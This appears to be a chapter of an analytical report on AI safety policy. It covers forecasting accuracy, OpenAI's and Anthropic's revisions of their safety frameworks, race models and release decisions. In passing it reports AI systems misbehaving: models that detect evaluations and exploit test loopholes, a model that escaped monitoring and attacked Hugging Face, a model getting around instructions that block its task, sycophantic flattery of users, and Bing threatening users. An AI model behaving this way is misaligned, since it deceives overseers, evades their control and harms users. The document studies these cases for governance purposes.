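More testing may not produce better evidence either. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice. In the earlier example, the 1% yearly chance of harm might reflect a 60% chance that a model is dangerous and a 40% chance that it is harmless. If the planned test passes every harmless model but also half of the dangerous ones, a pass would lower the chance that the model is dangerous from 60% to 43%, and the yearly chance of harm from 1% to about 0.7%. A measure that protected people for more than a year and a half would still be worth its price after a pass, so neither result would change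 the decision to adopt it, and there would be no point in waiting for the test.

In 2025, several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They took this precaution without waiting for conclusive evidence, which is roughly what the judges in the shareholders' case thought TEPCO should have done.

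In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote several respectable defenders of waiting before disagreeing with them. The investor Martin Casado would rely on existing regulation until people understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors want risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI) can't be meaningfully estimated, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate.

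Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Process regulation of AI could require developers to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. They argue that a lack of evidence may be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but is a reason to adopt process regulation, because it produces evidence. They list 15 process measures, including whistleblower protection and independent risk assessments.

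In the formula, process regulation has a low C. It also makes later studies more informative, which matters because evidence does not automatically accumulate while everyone waits. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice telling companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. They also point out that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. If companies have good reason not to record the evidence a government is waiting for, that evidence may never appear.

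Their other main argument is weaker. They compare statements from the AI debate with similar ones from the debates over tobacco and fossil fuels, and show how hard they are to tell apart. They also report that five members of Bommasani's group had company ties that the article did not disclose. This is a good reason to check such claims carefully, but an argument for waiting can be sound even if tobacco companies once used it. They end with a remark by a former head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". That is too strong, since a four-month study in the earlier example would have been worth the wait.

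The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Bommasani's group objected only to highly committal policy, and also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though without giving regulators a definite role. The camps still disagree mostly about how much of a burden (C) such measures would impose. Casper and colleagues consider the paperwork negligible compared with the risks, and note that large developers already do much of it voluntarily. Someone who expects reporting duties to lead to heavier regulation, or to burden small developers, will estimate a higher C.

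### How accurate AI forecasts have been

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that forecasts of AI catastrophe have no track record to check. But we can now check a fair number of forecasts of AI progress, which matters because people often ask for more evidence by arguing that such forecasts are hype.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about threats to humanity. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a history of unusually accurate predictions. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of its 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts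 had given that an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. They had overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply slow to believe in new technology. The four misses on AI had much the same cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, so they should count as closer to one mistake than four.

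A later survey had more mixed results. Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted the state of AI a year later. Most had found the survey through a newsletter and social media, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

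| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

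The respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, but OpenAI did raise it. Many respondents were too cynical about the companies, expecting them to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why respondents guessed too low on Cybench.

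The best-known forecast that overshot is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within about two and a half years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, finds that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The forecast for the top score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 was 85%, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than forecast.

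Forecasts made in 2026 have mostly been too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's August review of ten predictions from January, finds that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. AI was well ahead of expectations in mathematics, but had not come close to organizing a wedding. In April and May, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that by the end of the year, the longest programming task a model could complete 80% of the time would be one that takes a person 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR's result for Mythos nearly reached that figure before the survey closed.

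Forecasts of AI progress have therefore missed in both directions, and there is little support for the general charge of hype. Correcting for these errors also may not change a decision much. Someone who relied on *AI 2027* and then adjusted for progress at 65% of its predicted pace would expect a milestone due in 12 months to arrive in about 18. The extra six months might be enough for a useful study, but they are hardly a reason to ignore the warning.

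The record of past forecasts cannot settle who is right about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on the risk of human extinction. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast the next year about equally well. The expert panel's median date for AGI, if it comes this century, is 2050. The AI Futures Project, after correcting for the slower pace, calculated that the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The institute can score its next batch of long-range questions in 2030, too late to help anyone prepare if the earlier dates are right.

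## How AI companies revise their own safety thresholds

An organization can avoid postponing action endlessly by agreeing in advance what it must do if a test gives a certain result. AI companies do this in their frontier safety frameworks, making the commitment before anyone knows which product it will delay. But the companies can rewrite these rules, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

### How a test result becomes an obligation

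Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. Staff run tests meant to indicate when a model may be that capable, and the Safety Advisory Group uses the results to judge whether it has crossed the threshold. If it has, OpenAI must meet a stricter security standard and add safeguards against misuse before it releases the model.

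The company could loosen this obligation in four ways. It could redefine the threshold so that fewer models reach it, use a test that is less likely to reveal the ability, decide that an ambiguous result falls short of the threshold, or require weaker safeguards for models that cross it.

Outsiders can spot a new definition or response by comparing published versions. A lenient judgment is harder to detect because the wording is often vague enough to allow it. For example, the Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, but the framework does not define "many".

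### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI adopted its first framework, a beta version, in December 2023. It limited the development and release of models based on their level of risk, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, an archive of AI policies. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, made changes in all four places.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limited close tracking to abilities that could lead to a severe harm that was plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The framework dropped persuasion, which the company had rated in earlier models, and left it to other rules, such as restrictions on using OpenAI's tools for political campaigning. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. The framework also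 made AI's ability to improve itself a separate tracked category. Requiring that a risk be measurable makes sense if the rule depends on tests, but it leaves out dangers that nobody has yet learned to measure.

The new version also relied more on automated tests, with occasional deeper checks by experts. OpenAI said this was because it was improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the change came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, who ran OpenAI's preparedness work, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Whether the change loosened the test depends on how good the automated checks are. A company can run them on every model, but they may miss what an expert would find.

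Under the framework, the advisory group was to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. The company's leaders could also decide without the group, so that the group could not "filibuster".

The most disputed change allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the rival.

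The cost-loss rule gives this provision some support. Suppose a company's safeguards stop 99% of 10,000 attempts at misuse, and a rival then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only half. People whom the first company turns away can try the rival, so the first company's safeguards prevent less harm and may no longer be worth their cost. But the condition that the company remain more protective than its rival is weak, because the company could meet it by stopping 51% of attempts, which would let 4,900 through instead of 100. Only the condition about overall risk might prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition holds. If every careful company had such a provision, the least careful one could lead the others to weaken their safeguards toward its level.

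Version 2 required OpenAI to halt further development of any model that reached Critical until the company had "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had therefore set the threshold without deciding what it would require. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had placed at this level and set out safeguards for it. OpenAI had first concluded 25 days earlier that Astra might be that capable. Unless it had drafted the standard before then, OpenAI wrote it knowing which model would have to meet it, and so lost the main advantage of deciding in advance.

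### How binding the framework is

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined what version 2 of the framework requires. They compared the risks it covers with those in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories. To assess how binding it is, they used a theory of "affordances", the actions an object makes possible for its users. In this theory, an object can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action, and only demands and refusals cannot be bypassed. They classified the framework's clauses by their effect on the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee.

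One analysis of OpenAI's safety framework found that it requests tests for a small minority of risks but requires none. The framework gives 21 of the 24 risk categories low priority for testing, though OpenAI does test its models for some of these risks anyway. The analysis also concluded that the framework encourages the company to release models with a "Medium" capability for severe harm and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the advisory group's members, is responsible for funding the tests and can reject the group's advice. The board can reverse such a decision, but only if a member presses for it.

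The first finding does not distinguish a strict policy from a lax one. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework cannot demand anything because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but by that reasoning no voluntary policy could. "Encourages" is also too strong a word for how the framework treats Medium models. OpenAI dropped the ratings "low" and "medium" because they had not affected its decisions, so the framework allows such releases without urging them. Still, outsiders had been able to tell from a published Medium rating that a model was getting closer to the level at which safeguards became compulsory.

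The most useful finding is that the chief executive, Sam Altman, can set aside the advice of the company's own safety experts, and the framework does not require anyone else to agree first. Coggins and colleagues weaken this finding slightly by saying that Altman co-leads the board's safety committee, which he had left in September 2024, but the finding holds without that detail.

A study of a safety framework's text can show only what the framework allows a company to do. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, which is more than Coggins and colleagues think its framework could have forced it to do.

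### OpenAI's 2026 rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company considered the document, most of which dated from December 2023, a poor fit for the systems it was now building. The framework required safeguards for High models mainly at release, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested.

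OpenAI began requiring its new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one called Sol. Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the model that escaped had gone unmonitored because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Any rule that depends on estimated capability can fail in this way, because staff who underestimate a model may also leave out the monitoring that would have corrected their estimate.

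In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring the company to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are written, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear industries already rely on them. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate controls for research, use by staff and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

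Under a threshold rule, a company may go ahead unless a test reveals danger, so a poor test, which may miss the danger, favors going ahead. A safety case instead requires the company to show that going ahead is safe, which is harder to do with a poor test. NASA had reversed this burden of proof by the night before Challenger's launch. But even with a safety case, the company still writes the argument and decides whether to accept it. Thiokol's 1984 calculation that the O-rings could lose only a limited amount of rubber was also a written argument based on evidence.

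In August, it was still unclear whether the next framework would make the emergency safeguards permanent, a question raised in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Who would carry out the framework was also in dispute. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company said that the team still existed.

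### Anthropic's early revisions

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels that required stricter safeguards for more capable models. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, says that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrow its safety procedures.

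In its revision log, Anthropic (2026) is unusually candid about why it made some of the changes. In the policy's first year, the company finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued that the delay had produced better tests and that rushed tests may not reveal everything a model can do. That is a fair reason for some flexibility, since two careful tests a year may reveal more than four hasty ones. But a two-week grace period would also have covered the three-day delay, without doubling the time a model could develop between tests.

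The same review also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. The policy had envisaged tests that would establish a safety margin for models scaled up sixfold, but in one domain Anthropic had not designed its tests to do this, because nobody knew how to predict that margin with confidence. Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls had made its models meaningfully less safe. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better way of tracking whether it followed them.

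Version 2.1, from March 2025, was mostly stricter. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the threshold for AI research into one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically speeding up progress.

Six weeks later, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. Sophisticated insiders are hard to stop, and a standard that nobody can meet is of little use. But Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month, so it narrowed the standard just as it had to start meeting it.

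### When a test stops distinguishing

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that the score no longer separates the dangerous ones from the rest. Suppose half of new models could help someone make a biological weapon, and 95% of those do well on a test of biological knowledge. If only 10% of the harmless models do well, a good score raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 50% to 90%, and a poor score lowers it to 5%. If models become so knowledgeable that 90% of the harmless ones also do well, a good score raises the chance only to 51%.

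Anthropic (2026), in a post explaining version 3.0 of its policy, wrote that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. The results could no longer support a strong argument that the biological risk was low, but they didn't show that it was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic says that in cases like this, it assumed the risk was high and applied the safeguards.

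In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerns the automation of entry-level AI research. It admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". A test could once have settled the question, but the company now had to rely heavily on its own judgment. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and to explain how it had reduced them.

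Anthropic also published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. When it launched the previous model, it had promised to write one for every later model that was clearly more capable. The threshold would have required something similar, so the judgment that the model fell short of it may have reduced safety only slightly. But that judgment meant that the company's policy did not require the report. Subjective assessments also leave more room for motivated reasoning.

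### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Two weeks after that determination, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It no longer commits Anthropic to pause unilaterally. A public roadmap of safety goals replaces some hard commitments. Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade itself on them. The policy also requires a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

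Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, so crossing one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. As an example, it cited a RAND report on protecting models from the most capable state hackers, which calls the necessary level of security "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but said this would defeat the policy's purpose.

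In the press, Anthropic's representatives put more weight on competition. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation to Business Insider.

These arguments are not equally strong. If no company can meet a security standard alone, a promise to pause until it does is a promise to stop indefinitely, and a company that won't keep that promise does better to say so beforehand. Ambiguous tests are a weaker reason, because a company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous has grounds for more caution, as Anthropic itself concluded about biology. The argument about competitors assumes that a pause would achieve nothing, which may be true,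 but companies also have a motive to believe it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such commitments from any AI company worthless. Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it did not ignore a pause that was already due. But people had relied on the rule being there when it was needed, and they can't rely much on a commitment that the company can withdraw as that time approaches.

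This criticism does not show that other developers are safer. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's, and a company that never promised to pause cannot be accused of breaking that promise. Companies will learn to make fewer promises if critics punish only broken ones, but the promises they do make will mean little if nobody objects when a company withdraws one.

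Anthropic has since revised the policy three more times. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company may still pause whenever it sees fit. In Coggins and colleagues' terms, the policy once requested a pause and now only allows one. Version 3.1 also clarified that the threshold for AI research meant a doubling in the rate of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. Anthropic says it had always meant this and that the change was not significant, but the two readings could differ widely. If progress depended equally on research work and computing power, and grew with the square root of their product, doubling productivity would speed up progress by only 41%. Productivity would have to quadruple to double the rate of progress.

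Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the new threshold better matches the danger it is concerned about.

### Learning or normalization

An AI company may revise its safety thresholds because it is learning from experience or because it is getting used to danger, which is known as normalizing deviance. Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell the two apart. If a company is learning, they expect its revisions to follow new information about safety and to strengthen or refine its thresholds. If it is normalizing deviance, they expect its revisions to follow competitive events, use more permissive language, and further entrench provisions for adjusting to competitors.

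| Date | Revision | What preceded it | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0: longer interval between tests | A missed deadline | Looser |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1: new weapons threshold | No event given | Stricter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI version 2: provision about rivals, persuasion removed, self-improvement tracked separately | More frequent releases, reports of shortened safety reviews | Mixed |
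| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2: more insiders excluded from the security standard | The approach of the standard's first use | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0: pause dropped, regular risk reports added | Ambiguous tests, competition, little regulation | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1: research threshold clarified | Readers' comments | Unclear |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2: outside review at the trust's request | No event given | Stricter |
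| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3: weapons threshold revised | No event given | Unclear |
| August to November 2026 | OpenAI: compulsory monitoring, safety documents, staged reviews | The Hugging Face attack, the Astra assessment | Stricter |

OpenAI's changes in 2026 fit learning best. The company found that its models were more dangerous than it had assumed and tightened its rules where they had failed. But embarrassment could have led to the same changes, because the attack was public and had an identifiable victim. The provision about rivals in OpenAI's version 2 is the clearest sign of normalization in Barkett and colleagues' sense. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lists an appendix of commitments related to competitors in its contents.

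Version 3.0 followed both kinds of event, so its timing doesn't show which kind prompted it. The changes themselves are better evidence. Learning that tests are unreliable could explain why Anthropic added risk reports and outside reviews, but not why it removed the pause. Anthropic relied on arguments about competitors, politics and what one company can achieve alone to justify that change.

Versions 2.0 and 2.2 do not fit either category well, because neither followed an obvious move by a competitor or a discovery about how dangerous the models were. Anthropic made one revision after missing a requirement and the other shortly before it had to meet one. NASA made the same type of change when it waived its rule on backup seals less than a week before a flight. Barkett and colleagues' test would be better with a third category for rules that a company relaxes because it has trouble complying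 with them.

Nine revisions by two companies are too few to establish a pattern. Three are clearly stricter, and four are looser on at least one important point. Suppose three of those seven had followed safety news and the other four had followed competitive events. Even if these events had no effect on the revisions, the three stricter ones would all match the safety news by chance one time in 35. The actual record fits much less closely, so a match like it would occur by chance more often.

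Competitors also release models so often that almost any revision would come soon after a release. If rivals released a notable model once a month on average, at random times, the chance of at least one release in the two months before a given revision would be 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. Researchers could make the test fairer by deciding in advance which competitive events count and how recent they must be, and by having people rate each change as stricter or looser without knowing its date. They could also include other developers, such as Google DeepMind, which adopted a broadly similar framework within months of Anthropic's first one.

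## How release decisions are made when safety tests bring bad news

A safety framework sets out what a company should do about a bad test result. But the result often arrives only weeks before a planned release. Rivals may be about to release something too, and that competition gives the company an incentive to go ahead. An early attempt to work out the strength of this incentive appeared in 2013.

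### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

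A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing, which costs it ε/n. Teams go on cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

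s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Neither team has miscalculated.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
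|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity each make disaster more likely here, although more teams can slightly reduce the danger if μ is large and each team knows only its own capability. Danger falls as μ rises because a team gains less by skimping on precautions. If μ is close to zero, teams take no precautions.

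The less obvious result is that teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak. When every team knows every team's capability, the leading team always wins, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, so it is less careful when its lead is small. AI companies publish benchmark scores and study each other's models, so they are probably closer to this last case than to the first.

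For release decisions, the model's biggest omission is that no team ever receives bad news. Each team knows from the start exactly how dangerous its AI will be, whereas a company usually finds out from a test, after it has paid to build the AI. The model also has one race with one winner, but companies release one AI system after another and can withdraw them. Precautions never help a team win in the model, but in practice customers may well avoid an AI system that deceives them. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out.

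The last assumption matters. In the many-round race modelled in *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that ignore safety move faster and save money, but they alone bear the risk. Some AI harms are more like this than like a shared catastrophe. If a company's model breaks into someone else's systems, the company faces the lawsuits and bad press, and its rivals may benefit. This suggests that companies will act more readily on warnings of harms that outsiders could trace to them.

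*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion about shared catastrophes. Investors who face a large, irreversible loss normally do better to wait, but waiting becomes less attractive if coming first is worth far more than coming second. In the paper's model, players race however large the catastrophe would be. That could happen if, for example, a rival is going to run a 10% risk of catastrophe whatever a company does. The company can't remove that risk by waiting, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision.

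*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the premise that racing is worthwhile whatever the other side does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that the benefits of winning may be smaller than racers think. If so, racing can leave a racer worse off, even without counting harm to others. Much then depends on whether companies respond to each other's restraint.

### Two releases of GPT-4o

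OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that handles text, speech and images, on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the date. According to its sources, the company had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

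The completed tests did not show the model to be dangerous, and OpenAI later rated it a medium risk, a level at which its framework allowed release. The decision to release it was therefore defensible. The schedule was harder to defend, because a week leaves little time to check a worrying result, and people who have already sent out the invitations have reason to hope the result is a fluke. If managers refused employees' requests for more time, as the newspaper's account suggests, they disregarded a warning about the process, though not about any known danger.

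A year later OpenAI had a more specific warning about the same model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o made it sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

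Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, most of which looked good. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users, and the people who tried it seemed to like it. But experienced staff had spent time talking to the model, in sessions OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them thought it felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

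OpenAI considered holding back the update because of the testers' impressions, then released it because users had liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

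OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" only after the complaints. Before the release, it was weighing a vague unease against good numbers, and many companies would have gone with the numbers. But the numbers were poor evidence about sycophancy. Users tend to like a flattering model, so the A/B test would probably have gone well whether or not the update was sycophantic.

Suppose that one update in ten has a serious problem of this kind. Suppose also that users like 90% of the updates with the problem and 80% of those without it, while expert testers are uneasy about 60% and 20% respectively. Good user scores then raise the probability of a problem only from 10% to 11%. The testers' unease, if it is independent of the scores, raises it to 27%. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so holding it for another week would have done little harm. Disregarding the testers was an understandable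 mistake, but still a mistake even given what OpenAI knew at the time. Rather like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers had a well-founded concern but no number to attach to it.

OpenAI then promised to block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability and flaws in a model's personality, even when it could not measure them precisely and the user data looked good. Until then, it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress.

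### Anthropic's precautions in 2025 and 2026

In the same month that OpenAI explained its decision, Anthropic made nearly the opposite one. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, a stricter set of safeguards that it had never used before. The company had not established that the model needed them. But in a trial in which people tried to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon, those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out a dangerous level of help from Opus 4, though it had done so for all its earlier models.

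The new safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also made the model harder to steal, for example by limiting how fast data could leave its servers. It called the step "precautionary and provisional" and said it might relax the safeguards if further work showed the model did not need them. It has used the same standard for later flagship models.

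Anthropic's decision to release the model with safeguards is a good example of acting on a warning while the evidence is incomplete. If Anthropic was wrong about the danger, the classifiers wasted some computing power and frustrated a few biologists by blocking their harmless questions. Releasing the model without safeguards would have been a worse mistake if the danger was real, because Anthropic could not have taken back what people learned. But the decision was comparatively easy because Anthropic didn't have to postpone the release.

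In spring 2026 Anthropic gave up more. Its Mythos model could find serious flaws in software and also exploit them, which is why the company let only selected organizations use it, according to MacRumors (2026). They included Apple and could use the model to repair their own software before attackers had anything comparable. The restriction was still in place in August. (The US government also forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models for a few weeks that summer, but the limited release was the company's own decision.)

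Anthropic had presumably hoped to sell its best model widely, so the restriction cost it revenue, though it could still charge the selected customers and sell its other models. The restriction also set a precedent. Once one company has sold a powerful model to a few customers first, another can do the same without looking weak. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likens OpenAI's later release of Astra to that of Mythos. The race model leaves out such imitation, because in it a team can respond to a rival's caution only by overtaking the rival.

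### OpenAI's pauses

By July 2026 OpenAI had paused internal access to a model for long-running tasks, after it behaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had "done a good thing" by pausing and by describing the problem in detail. But he thought the remedy, better monitoring, would reduce the number of incidents without changing a model's underlying tendency to get around instructions that block a task.

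The attack on Hugging Face and the assessment of Astra triggered the August pause. On 7 August, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Anthropic had used the same reasoning for Opus 4. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

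On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed its two-week training pause in the past tense, so the pause was probably over by then. Many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work due to move first. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not separate the effects of the pause's two triggers, so it is unclear whether the test result alone would have led to the pause.

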